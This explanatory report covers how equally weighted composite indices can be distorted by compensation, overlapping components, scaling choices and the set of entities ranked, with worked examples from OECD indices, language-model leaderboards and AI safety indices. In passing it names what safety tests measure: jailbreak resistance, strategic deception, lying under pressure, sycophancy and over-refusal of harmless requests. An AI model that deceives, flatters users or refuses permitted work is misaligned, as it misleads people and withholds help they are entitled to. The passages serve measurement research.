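# Equally weighted composite indices: when one strong score distorts a ranking, and how to check

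## What a composite index is and how one strong score can lift a rank

A composite index combines several scores into a single number, which is used to rank countries, universities, companies or AI models. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, combines income per head, education and life expectancy to rank countries by more than income alone. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a 2006 review that listed more than 160 composite indices.

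The case for a composite index is mostly practical. Readers take in one number more easily than twenty, and newspapers print rankings but not tables of statistics. Opponents' main objection is that the choice of how much each score counts is arbitrary. The OECD also warns that an index may hide serious failings in some of the things it covers. An entity with one excellent score and several poor ones can finish above a rival that does fairly well on everything.

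### The weighted mean

In this report, an entity is whatever the index ranks, such as a country, a university, a company or an AI model. A component is one of the scores that go into the index. Other sources call it an indicator, a dimension, a domain or a sub-index. A component's stated weight is the multiplier that the index's makers give it. Stated weights normally add up to one, so in an equally weighted index with three components, each gets a third.

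Most indices are weighted means. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, write the score of one entity on an index with k components in the usual way:

Y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the entity's score on component i, after the makers convert all components to a common scale, and wᵢ is that component's stated weight. With equal weights, Y is the ordinary average.

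In a weighted mean, the weights work as rates of exchange between components, although index makers usually present them as statements of importance. Paruolo and colleagues point out that the ratio of two weights fixes how far one component must rise to make up for a one-point fall in another. Under equal weights the rate is one for one, whatever the components are, so a one-point gain on income exactly offsets a one-point loss on life expectancy. The extent to which a high score on one component makes up for a low score on another is called compensation.

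Compensation is what allows one strong score to lift a rank. Take two entities, A and B, and three components with equal weights:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 40 | 45 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 58 | 59 | 59 |
| A minus B | +35 | −18 | −14 | +1 |

A ranks first, although B does better on two components out of three. The mean counts points and takes no notice of how many components an entity wins. B's two leads come to 32 points together, A's single lead is 35, and the 3 points left over, divided by three, give A its margin of one. Had A scored 91 on the first component, which would still have been much the highest score in the table, B would have ranked first. (So it would under some other ways of combining the same six scores, such as multiplying them.)

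The OECD handbook's running example, the Technology Achievement Index, includes a real pair of this kind. The United Nations built the index from eight components in 2001. Finland scores 74 and Japan 70, but their component scores differ widely. Japan is far ahead on patents, 100 to 19, and on technology exports, 100 to 63. Finland is far ahead on use of the Internet, 86 to 21, and on the share of young people studying science, mathematics and engineering at university, 100 to 36. It also has smaller leads on royalties and schooling. Both countries score 100 on telephones and electricity. A plain average of the eight scores reproduces the two totals to within a point, so it is easy to test the effect of removing a component. Without the university enrolment score, Japan moves ahead, by about 75 to 71.

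### Three things that "distortion" can mean

People who complain that a high score has distorted a ranking may mean any of three faults. Each requires different evidence, and an index can have one without the others.

A critic may object that an entity's rank depends on one component. Anyone with the component scores can check this by leaving that component out and comparing the entity's average with its rivals' averages. A's first place does depend on component 1, because without it A averages 42.5 and B averages 58.5.

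Or the complaint may be that a component has more influence than its stated weight. Here the claim is about the component, across all the entities in the ranking. Effective influence is how much a component accounts for the differences between entities' final scores, whatever its stated weight, and it can be very far from that weight. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who rates the staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, with a third of the weight on each. Suppose that the three scores are unrelated, but that publications differ much more from person to person: their variance, the standard measure of spread, is 7, while the variance of each of the other two is 1. The squared correlation between publications and the final rating is then 7/9. Publications account for about 78 per cent of the differences between members of staff, on a stated weight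 of 33 per cent. (For teaching and for administration the paper prints a figure of 1/63 each. By its own formula the figure should be 1/9, and the three shares then add up to one.)

Giving the three scores the same spread does not guarantee that they influence the final rating equally. In the second version of the example, the dean has equalized the spreads, but people who score well on teaching also tend to score well on administration, with a correlation of 0.7. The squared correlation with the final rating is now about 0.66 for teaching and for administration, but only 0.23 for publications. A researcher on the staff could fairly object that teaching counts nearly three times as much as research under a formula that appears to treat them alike. This can happen even if nobody has an extreme score. The imbalance comes from how the scores vary and correlate across the staff, so looking at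 one person's results will not reveal it.

The remaining complaint, aimed at the index's builder, is that the rank changes under other, equally reasonable choices. Every index involves decisions about what to include, how to scale it and how to weight it that a competent person could have made differently. Readers learn little about an entity from a rank that depends on one such decision. A's lead depends on the weighting. If the weight on component 1 varies and the other two components share the rest evenly, A leads only while component 1 has more than about 31.4 per cent of the weight. Equal weighting gives it 33.3 per cent. With weights of 30, 35 and 35 per cent, B leads by 58.95 to 58.25, and few people, if any, would argue that 33.3 per cent is right for component 1 and 30 is wrong.

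A's rank depends on one component and is also fragile, but a rank can have the first problem without the second. Consider a third entity, C, with scores of 100, 57 and 58 and a mean of 71.7. B beats C by one point on each of components 2 and 3, so C ranks above B only because of component 1. Yet B overtakes C only if the weight on component 1 drops below about 2.4 per cent, which would mean practically removing it from the index. C's rank is therefore very firm despite depending on one component, provided that the component belongs in the index.

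### When a large margin ought to count

A rank that rests on one component is therefore not an error in itself. Whether the reliance matters depends on what the scores measure and what the reader wants to know.

Suppose that A and B are vaccines, and that the three components are the percentages of infections they prevent for three equally common and equally dangerous strains of a disease. The mean is then the percentage of all infections that each vaccine prevents, which is 60 per cent for A and 59 per cent for B. A is therefore slightly better for the population as a whole. The mean already includes A's poor results against two of the strains, so marking A down again for being uneven would be a mistake.

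Now suppose that a traveller is going to a region where only the second strain circulates. A prevents 40 per cent of those infections and B prevents 58, so a traveller who chooses by the index makes the worse choice. The scores and the arithmetic are unchanged, but the reason for averaging was that the three strains were equally common, and that is no longer true. Many indices fall somewhere between these two cases. Their makers have no count of infections to base the weights on, and they use equal weights without knowing how much each component matters.

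The OECD notes that on some common scales, a component with extreme values has a greater effect on the index. It says that whether this is desirable depends on whether the makers want to reward exceptional results, valuing a few extremely good scores over many average ones. If they do not, they can exclude each entity's best and worst scores from the calculation or change the weights. It can be reasonable either to reward exceptional scores or to limit their effect, but readers can demand that the makers choose deliberately and state their choice. Readers can also demand that the exceptional score be genuine, since a data error can produce a 95 too.

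### The order of the work

Building an index involves a series of decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones. The OECD handbook sets out ten steps, which it calls an ideal sequence:

1. Theoretical framework: define what the index is to measure, and the parts it divides into.
2. Data selection: choose components that are relevant, sound and available for the entities in question.
3. Missing data: estimate the gaps, and record how reliable the estimates are.
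4. Multivariate analysis: study how the components relate to one another.
5. Normalisation: convert components with different units or ranges to a common scale.
6. Weighting and aggregation: set the weights, and decide how far components may compensate for one another.
7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis: find out how much the scores and ranks vary when the builder's choices vary, and which choices cause most of the variation.
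8. Back to the data: break the index down again to see what drives each result, and whether a few components dominate.
9. Links to other indicators: compare the index with related measures.
10. Visualisation: present the results clearly and accurately.

Someone judging a finished index can go through the same list, asking at each step what the makers did and whether they gave a reason. The three complaints relate to different steps. Breaking the index down again, as with Finland and Japan, shows whether a rank depends on one component. Uncertainty analysis shows whether the rank would hold if the makers had chosen differently. Excess influence arises earlier, from the relations between components and from the scale and weights the makers chose, though it may not be noticed until the index exists.

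A shorter guide from the same research centre, the European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* (2025), splits weighting and combining into separate steps and adds a check, before any uncertainty analysis, for components that dominate the index or barely register in it. As a rule of thumb, the guide counts a component as dominant if its correlation with the index is above 0.95, and as under-represented if the correlation is between −0.3 and 0.3. It also advises builders that defining the concept and choosing the components may take up to two thirds of their time. Much of what can go wrong happens before the weights are set, although arguments about published rankings tend to be about the weights.

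### Four indices of AI safety

The methods come largely from rankings of countries and universities, but they apply to any table of scores. Four published AI safety indices take a simple average of their components and make good test cases. Three rank language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the fourth ranks the companies that build the models.

HELM Safety, an index from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, is the mean of five test scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score indicates less risk (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, *HELM Safety*). BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions that invite a prejudiced answer. SimpleSafetyTests is a set of 100 plainly harmful requests. HarmBench contains further harmful requests and is meant to measure how well techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards work. AnthropicRedTeam draws on conversations in which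 testers tried to lead a model into harmful answers. XSTest mixes dangerous requests with innocent ones that sound dangerous, to catch models that refuse too much or too little.

A group of 45 research institutions produced TrustLLM, which uses more than 30 datasets to score each model on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Higher scores are better here too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reproduces these six scores with a total for each model, which matches their plain average to within rounding.

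The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, publishes the Risk Index on its AI Dashboard. The index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower scores are safer. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the tests cover help with hazardous virology questions (the refusal set of the Virology Capabilities Test), vulnerability to attacks on the model's safeguards (Agent Red Teaming), overconfidence on hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam – Miscalibration), lying under pressure (MASK), strategic deception in text-based scenarios (Machiavelli) and harmful actions in text-based adventure games (TextQuests Harm).

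The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, is based on expert judgement. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts read the evidence on 37 indicators and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, on the American scale from A+ (4.3) to F (0). The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall grade. The domains therefore have equal stated weights, but the experts could decide how much each indicator mattered within a domain. The nine indicators for current harms include the results of HELM Safety, TrustLLM and the Center for AI Safety's tests, so those three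 indices also feed into this one.

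## Choosing the components and avoiding double counting

In an equally weighted index, the choice of components determines how much each quality counts. If two components measure the same thing under different names, that thing counts double, and an entity that is strong in it gets credit twice.

In the earlier example, A led B by 60 to 59 because of its 95 on component 1. Adding a component that duplicates an existing one would provide no new information about A or B, but it could change the size of the lead or who holds it. If the makers add a fourth component that measures the same thing as component 1 and produces the same scores, 95 for A and 60 for B, then A averages 68.75 and B 59.25, so A's lead grows from one point to 9.5. If they duplicate component 2 instead, B leads by 58.75 to 55.

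According to the OECD handbook's general rule, if two components that move together have weights w₁ and w₂, the one thing they both measure has a weight of w₁ + w₂. The number of components on each topic also affects that topic's weight. If an index has six environmental components and two on health, all equally weighted, the environment gets three quarters of the total weight, even if the index's makers didn't intend this.

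Few index makers include an exact copy of a component. More often, two components with different names and contents rank the entities in nearly the same order.

### Finding the overlap

The simplest check is a correlation matrix, a table of the correlations between every pair of components. Spearman's rank correlation suits rankings because it compares only the order of the entities. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) suggests treating any pair above 0.9 as possibly redundant, and adding a new component only if its correlation with every existing one is below 0.7. These thresholds come from AI tests, so they may not suit other fields.

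Some positive correlation between components is normal, since they are supposed to be parts of one subject, and even a high correlation does not prove double counting. In the OECD's example of an index of readiness for e-business, the share of firms using the Internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. The two shares could measure the same thing, or they could measure two stages in adopting a technology that both deserve full weight. Which interpretation is right depends on what the index is for.

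A matrix shows only pairs, and with many components it is hard to read. Principal components analysis covers all the components at once. It replaces them with uncorrelated ones, each a weighted sum of the originals. The first captures as much of the variation between entities as a single sum can, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If the first captures nearly all the variation, the original components all separate the entities in much the same way. (Some index makers also use this analysis to set their weights.) The OECD warns that outliers, data revisions and small samples can change the results, and advises against the method when there are few entities relative to the number of components.

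Sha and Zhao condense the analysis into one figure, which they call effective dimensionality:

ED = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

Here σᵢ² is proportional to the variance that the i-th principal component captures. If one component captures all the variance, ED is 1, and if k components split it equally, ED is k. The formula comes from physics, where it is called the participation ratio.

Suppose that an index has three components with the same spread. The first two correlate at 0.9, and the third is unrelated to either. The variances of the principal components are then 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for what the first two share, 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for the difference between them, and 1 for the third. So

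ED = (1.9 + 0.1 + 1)² / (1.9² + 0.1² + 1²) = 9 / 4.62 ≈ 1.95

The three components behave like about two uncorrelated ones. When all k components have the same spread, ED can be calculated directly from the correlation matrix: ED = k² / (k + 2Σρ²), where the sum runs over all pairs of components. In the example this is 9 / (3 + 2 × 0.81), again 1.95.

ED falls below the number of things an index measures when some of them have more components than others. If the second component were an exact copy of the first, for example, ED would be 9/5, or 1.8, although the index would measure two things. The shortcut also squares the correlations, so a correlation of −0.9 reduces ED as much as one of +0.9, even though positively correlated components reinforce each other in an average and negatively correlated ones cancel out. It is therefore unwise to read ED without the correlation matrix.

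### Six benchmarks that behave like two

Sha and Zhao's main case is the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a ranking of language models from the AI company Hugging Face. It averages six benchmarks, or standard tests: IFEval (following instructions), BBH and MuSR (reasoning), MATH (mathematics), GPQA (science) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge of 14 subjects). Across 4,576 models, the six scores have an ED of 1.66, whereas unrelated scores would give almost exactly 6. The first principal component captures 76 per cent of the variance. When Sha and Zhao repeated the calculation on seven subsets, such as one developer's models or those above a certain size, ED stayed between 1.49 and 2.20.

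Most of the overlap is between BBH and MMLU-Pro. Their rank correlation is 0.96, and at least 0.88 in every subset, although BBH is supposed to test reasoning and MMLU-Pro knowledge. Removing MMLU-Pro changes ED by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, which correlates least with the others, changes it by 0.30, more than removing any other benchmark.

A benchmark that adds almost no information can still affect which model ranks first. Removing MMLU-Pro, which is largely redundant, leaves the ranking mostly unchanged, and nine of the top ten models stay in the top ten. But the leader falls to fourth, and 1,477 models move by more than 100 places. This happens mainly because the weights change. Whatever BBH and MMLU-Pro both measure drops from two sixths of the total weight to one fifth, while each of the other four benchmarks rises from one sixth to one fifth.

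Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 sets of random weights. The leader changed in 38 per cent of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. This is a severe test, because every possible set of weights is equally likely, including sets that give one benchmark nearly all the weight. When they kept the weights close to equal, the leader changed in only 12 per cent of the draws. The equal-weight leader ranks only 441st on MATH. That is still within the top tenth, but 440 models would be better choices for mathematics.

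The choice of benchmarks can matter even more. When Sha and Zhao used only IFEval, MATH and MuSR, which they picked for being relatively independent, just five of the original top ten remained. They also tried every set of four benchmarks and compared each resulting ranking with the full one using Kendall's τ, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. The closest match scored 0.943 and the least close 0.764. They conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights, though leaving a benchmark out is itself an extreme choice of weight, because it sets the weight to zero. The set that matched best includes both BBH and MMLU-Pro, but this is not a reason to keep both, because the full ranking already double-counts what they have in common.

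Other collections of AI tests show similar overlap. *Benchmark correlations*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 within categories and still 0.68 across them. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that the first principal component accounts for 79 per cent of the variance in a set of leading models. An average of a dozen such tests is largely one measurement repeated a dozen times. This does little harm if the index is meant to capture general ability, since repetition reduces error. But each near-duplicate added to the index reduces the share of the weight given to components like IFEval.

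Sha and Zhao describe ED as an upper bound and a screening tool, and warn against reading it as a count of separate skills. On pass/fail data it overstates the true number by a factor of 1.5 to 8. BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, has an ED of 29, but only about eight of its principal components are larger than random shuffling would produce, and only two or three reappear reliably when the set of models is split in half. ED cannot exceed the number of components or the number of entities, whichever is smaller. Two scores may also correlate only because today's models happen to be good at both. A low ED is not a defect in a test meant to measure one thing, such as MATH, which has an ED of 1.3.

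The figure also depends on which entities are in the table. With 10 models instead of 153, BigCodeBench's ED drops from 29 to 7. A correlation can even change sign. MATH and MuSR correlate at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but at −0.64 in a subset of 188 with a larger share of well-known models. An overlap found in one set of entities may not exist in another, so the makers need to repeat the check whenever the set changes much.

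### How well one number can track two components

Averaging two components that tend to move in opposite directions doesn't double count anything, but the average may be a poor measure of either. Sha and Zhao prove a limit on how well a composite of two components can track both, and a short derivation gives a slightly more general result.

Let s₁ and s₂ be two components with a correlation of ρ, and let c be the index. Rescale all three to have a variance of 1, so that correlations and covariances are the same. Then

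corr(c, s₁) + corr(c, s₂) = cov(c, s₁ + s₂) ≤ √(2 + 2ρ)

The inequality holds because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of c is 1, and that of s₁ + s₂ is √(2 + 2ρ). The smaller of the two correlations is at most half their sum, so it cannot exceed √(2 + 2ρ)/2 = √((1 + ρ)/2). An equally weighted average of s₁ and s₂ reaches this limit. The limit applies whatever else c contains, so adding components to the index cannot raise it.

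| Correlation between the two components | Highest correlation the index can have with both |
|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| −0.64 | 0.42 |

A single index can represent both BBH and MMLU-Pro almost perfectly, but in the subset of 188 models, no index can correlate above about 0.42 with both MATH and MuSR. The figure is approximate because the proof applies to ordinary correlations, while the −0.64 between MATH and MuSR is a rank correlation. Equal weights are the best compromise between two such components, but the resulting index is still a poor guide to either, and a reader would do better with the two scores side by side.

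Adding components can weaken the index's correlation with each one. If six components are unrelated and have the same spread, their average correlates with each at 1/√6, or about 0.41. An index whose components don't overlap at all will therefore be broad but only loosely related to any of them.

### Sharing the weight among duplicates

When two components measure the same ability, it is often better to have them share a weight than to drop one, because a second test helps to average out the errors of the first. Lin and Lin (2026) checked this in *Balance of Benchmarks* with a simulation that kept the total weight on each ability fixed and added either copies of an existing measurement or new ones. The new measurements reduced the error, while the copies left it unchanged.

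Grouping similar scores reduces double counting and is easy to follow. The Open LLM Leaderboard could first average BBH and MMLU-Pro, then average the result with the other four scores. BBH and MMLU-Pro would each have a tenth of the weight, and the others a fifth each. It is harder to decide which scores belong in a group. If the threshold is a correlation of 0.9, a pair at 0.91 shares one weight and a pair at 0.89 gets two, so a trivial revision of the data can double a component's weight relative to the ungrouped scores.

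Clone-robust weights avoid the sharp threshold. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, developed the idea partly for combining benchmarks. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, extended it to any measure of distance, with news feeds as their main example, where a campaign can post a thousand versions of one message. They start from a given distance between every two items. For an index, the distance could reflect how differently two components rank the entities, or how different their descriptions are. The weights must then meet four conditions:

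- Every item has a positive weight.
- Items in equivalent positions have equal weights.
- A small change in the distances causes only a small change in the weights.
- Adding a near-copy of an item takes weight from that item's neighbours and leaves distant items almost untouched.

The construction starts by choosing a radius and linking every pair of items within that distance of each other. Items with exactly the same links form a class, counting each item as linked to itself. Each class receives an equal share of the total weight, divided equally among its members. The construction repeats these steps for every radius up to some maximum and averages the resulting weights.

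Suppose components X and X′ are 0.1 apart, both are 1 away from Y, and the radius runs from 0 to 0.5. At radii below 0.1 there are no links, so each component gets a weight of one third. At larger radii X and X′ form one class and get a quarter each, while Y gets half. Radii below 0.1 make up a fifth of the range, so the average weights are about 0.27 for X, 0.27 for X′ and 0.47 for Y. As X′ moves closer to X, these weights move smoothly towards 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

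Lin and Lin tried a related scheme on real scores. They collected 5,371 developer-published results for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which cover about a tenth of the possible pairings. Software converts each benchmark's written description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions lie close together. A benchmark's weight is inversely proportional to how crowded its neighbourhood is. Five benchmarks with identical descriptions and no other close neighbours would each get a fifth of a normal weight.

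Lin and Lin tested the scheme on eight benchmarks, one at a time, by adding four exact copies of the benchmark and recalculating the ranking, which ideally would not change. When they simply averaged standardised scores, models moved 5.9 places on average. Keeping equal weights but first adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty reduced this to 1.95 places, and using density weights reduced it to 0.63. The protection was incomplete, as one model still moved 44 places.

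The first version of the density weights failed when scores were missing. Lin and Lin repeated the test with copies that covered only a quarter of the models that had the original score. Density weights then did worse than equal weights, with an average movement of 0.76 places compared with 0.68, because a model with the original score but no copies got only a fifth of the weight intended for that benchmark. Calculating the crowding separately for each model, using only the benchmarks it had scores for, reduced the movement to 0.15. Lin and Lin also tested a more natural case, in which third parties had measured 13 of the benchmarks again. The new results raised those benchmarks' share of the total weight from 34 to 44 per cent under equal weighting, but only to 36 per cent under the corrected scheme.

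Lin and Lin tested whether density weights make a ranking more accurate by holding back some benchmarks and checking how well each ranking predicted the results on them. Density weights changed the rank correlation by −0.0016 in one comparison and +0.0022 in another, and neither difference is distinguishable from zero. Using all the benchmarks instead of a selected ten raised the correlation by about 0.035. Sharing weights is therefore justified as protection against accidents or tricks in the list of components, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes the ranking a better predictor. Weights based on descriptions may also miss the overlap in a pair like BBH and MMLU-Pro, which have different stated subjects but nearly the same results.

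### What belongs in a safety index

A safety index may count general capability several times, even though its makers never meant to count it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether AI safety tests measure anything apart from a model's general capability. Many of them work at the Center for AI Safety, which now publishes the Risk Index. For 26 chat models, they used the first principal component of the results on 12 capability benchmarks as each model's capability score. This component captured 71 per cent of the variance among the models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and the score on each safety test, with safety scores arranged so that higher always means safer.

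| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | Social bias | 77% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −37% |
| TAP attacks on HarmBench | Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −43% |
| Machiavelli | Harmful conduct in text games | −50% |
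| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety tests are closely tied to capability. They define "safetywashing" as presenting capability gains as progress on safety. A safety index that averaged the first three tests in the table would come close to ranking models by capability.

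Intuition does not reliably predict which tests are affected, as the two halves of BBQ show. The scoring formula also matters. The Brier score and the root-mean-square calibration error are both commonly used to check whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score correlates with plain accuracy at 95.5 per cent, and the calibration error at only 20.1 per cent.

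Whether to leave out a test that tracks capability is debatable and depends on the purpose of the index. Ren and colleagues want safety tests that are independent of capability, because they want to see progress that would not have come from building larger models anyway. But a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users in that respect, whatever the cause. An index meant to help people choose a model can therefore include a test of truthfulness even if capable models do well on it. An index that gives developers credit for their work on safety has much less reason to include such a test, since it would reward whoever trained the largest model. A low correlation with capability does not prove that a test is good either, since random numbers would also have a low correlation.

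Later results are more mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend towards dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general quality. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same kind, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Accuracy on BBQ, one of HELM Safety's five tests, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias.

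Desai and colleagues also found that safety tests with the same label often disagree. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations were often near zero or negative. The tests may still be sound, because "bias" may cover several different things, but a builder cannot group two tests just because their names match. Models that refused more harmful requests also strongly tended to refuse more harmless ones, so averaging the two scores rewards balance but hides whether a model refuses too much or too little.

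Tests can overlap in method as well as subject. Desai and colleagues studied tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that using a language model as the grader predicted which tests would correlate. Once they accounted for this, sharing a subject did not predict correlation. Language models grade four of HELM Safety's five tests, so a quirk in the graders could affect tests carrying up to four fifths of the stated weight.

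Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined those four tests across 81 models in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. The average pass rate was between 92 and 94 per cent on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful requests in XSTest. Nearly every model passes nearly every item, so these tests add almost the same amount to every total and hardly affect the order. The pass rate on HarmBench was 67 per cent, which leaves more room for differences, but HarmBench measures more than one thing. A statistical model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer text and requests for copyrighted material predicted results better than any statistical model with a single ability. Group sizes also affect the weighting within HarmBench. Of the 398 items analysed, 100 ask for copyrighted text and 56 concern chemical or biological harm, so copyright has nearly twice the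 weight.

Such checks are hard to run on a small index, because correlations among a few entities are unreliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared safety tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. With seven models, two of the tests appeared to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew sets of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the sets showed a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, so its makers could not reliably tell from its grades which domains overlap. They would have to judge that from what each domain covers.

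## Putting scores on one scale and treating missing results

Index makers must normalise measures such as years of life expectancy and dollars of income, putting them on a common scale, before averaging them. This step affects how much each component counts, and so does the way they handle missing scores.

### Four ways to rescale a score

Let x be one entity's score on one component. The usual conversions are these:

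- Min-max scaling: x′ = 100 × (x − min) / (max − min). The bottom of the range becomes 0 and the top becomes 100.
- z-score: z = (x − mean) / standard deviation. The result is the number of standard deviations by which the entity is above or below the average.
- Rank: the entity's place on that component. Counting from the bottom, the best of n entities gets n.
- Distance to a fixed target: x′ = 100 × x / T, where T is a level that the makers set in advance.

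If low scores are good on some components and high scores are good on others, the index's makers must also reverse one group, for instance by subtracting each score from 100. Combining HELM Safety with the Risk Index would require this.

The four methods treat an outlier differently. Suppose that five entities score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100:

| Raw score | Min-max | z-score | Rank | Percentage of a target of 50 |
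|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −0.95 | 1 | 20 |
| 20 | 11 | −0.63 | 2 | 40 |
| 30 | 22 | −0.32 | 3 | 60 |
| 40 | 33 | 0.00 | 4 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.90 | 5 | 200 |

Under min-max scaling, the outlier sets the top of the scale and squeezes the other four scores into the bottom third. If the top score were 50 instead of 100, the other four would get 0, 25, 50 and 75. With the top score at 100, the component does little to separate those four entities but puts the fifth 67 points ahead of the next best.

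The z-scores show the same pattern because the outlier inflates the standard deviation. Neighbours would be 0.71 apart if the top score were 50, but are only 0.32 apart when it is 100. But z-scores have a ceiling. If the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by n, no z-score among n entities can exceed √(n − 1), which is 2 for five entities and about 2.6 for eight. Replacing the 100 in the table with a million would raise its z-score only from 1.90 to just under 2.

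Ranks remove the outlier's advantage, because a score of 100 beats 40 by one place, just as 41 would. In the earlier example, A's 35-point lead on component 1 shrinks to one place, and B wins because it is ahead on the other two components. But ranks also turn trivial differences into whole places. On a test where most models score between 0.98 and 1.00, a couple of wrong answers can move a model down half the table.

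With distance to a target, the outlier doesn't affect the four ordinary scores. The outlier itself scores 200, unless the index's makers cap the scale at 100. A cap gives no credit for exceeding the target, which is sensible for a component such as the share of homes with electricity but harder to defend for one such as income.

### The range as a hidden weight

Apart from ranks and caps, all these methods subtract one constant from the raw score and divide by another. If a and b are those constants, the index is

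Y = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − aᵢ) / bᵢ

Subtracting aᵢ shifts every entity by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged, but dividing by bᵢ can change the order because one raw point on component i adds wᵢ/bᵢ to the index. In min-max scaling, bᵢ is the component's range, so with equal stated weights, a component with a range half as wide as another's counts twice as much per raw point.

A small change to the scale of one component can reverse the ranking of A and B, even though each component keeps its stated weight of a third. On components that run from 0 to 100, A leads by 60 to 59. Suppose the index's makers decide that scores below 10 or above 90 on component 2 are unrealistic, and rescale that component between those end points. A's 40 becomes 37.5 and B's 58 becomes 60, so B leads by about 59.7 to 59.2. With end points of 30 and 70, A gets 25 on component 2 and B gets 70, so B leads by 63 to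 55.

Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues (2024), in *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators*, tested this on published indices. They changed the minimum and maximum of each component's scale and kept the data, the stated weights and the method of combining fixed. The rankings changed markedly in the Environmental Performance Index and in the European Union's Digital Economy and Society Index, and they list 15 other indices with the same kind of scaling. They conclude that components with narrow ranges are overweighted, and that index makers cannot treat scaling and weighting as independent steps. They also cite a 2010 study by Kovacevic and Aguña, who found that the choice of minimum values, like the weights, was a source of uncertainty in the Human Development Index. Governments use such indices. Hungary, for example, drew on the digital index when it wrote its national digital strategy.

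Calling a component "overweighted" assumes that there is a correct weight to compare with. When components have different units, no exchange rate between raw points is neutral, so the makers have to choose one. Using z-scores gives every component the same spread, but as the example of the university dean showed, equal spreads do not guarantee equal influence. Before publishing the index, the makers can work out the exchange rates that their end points imply and ask whether anyone would defend them, for example if one extra year of schooling counts as much as six years of life expectancy. They can then publish these rates with the index.

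Scores that share a natural scale may not need rescaling, and rescaling them anyway can do harm. HELM Safety's scores, for example, all run from 0 to 1. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 report, eight models score between 0.81 and 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests and between 0.47 and 0.99 on HarmBench. Min-max scaling between the lowest and highest scores would stretch SimpleSafetyTests by a factor of about 5.3 and HarmBench by 1.9. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 requests, so one bad answer would then lower a model's score on that component by more than five points out of 100, and the model that scored 0.81 would get zero.

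### Fixed end points and newcomers

The end points of a min-max scale can be fixed values, such as 0 and 100, or the lowest and highest scores among the entities in the table. The second option needs no judgement and always uses the whole scale, but it makes each entity's result depend on which other entities are in the table. In the next example, the index is the equally weighted average of two components, the end points come from the table, and Entity S joins later.

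| Entity | Component 1 | Component 2 | Index before S joins | Index after S joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 36 | 70 | 60 |
| Q | 60 | 60 | 75 | 50 |
| R | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 44 | 100 | – | 55 |

Before S is added, Q leads P by 75 to 70. S scores 100 on component 2, which widens that component's range from 40 points to 80 and halves the value of Q's advantage there. P overtakes Q, although neither one's raw scores have changed. With fixed end points of 0 and 100, Q would lead P by 60 to 58 with or without S.

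Z-scores have the same weakness, because the newcomer changes the mean and the standard deviation. Ranks do too, because a newcomer that falls between two entities on one component puts an extra place between them. Such scaling also makes an index hard to compare across years, since a country's score may fall because another country improved or because the makers added a new one.

Fixed end points avoid this, but the index's makers have to judge where to put them, and Kelemen and colleagues found that this judgement can decide ranks. Fixed end points also go out of date. Once several entities pass the maximum, the makers must let scores exceed 100, cap them, or move the end point and recalculate the earlier years.

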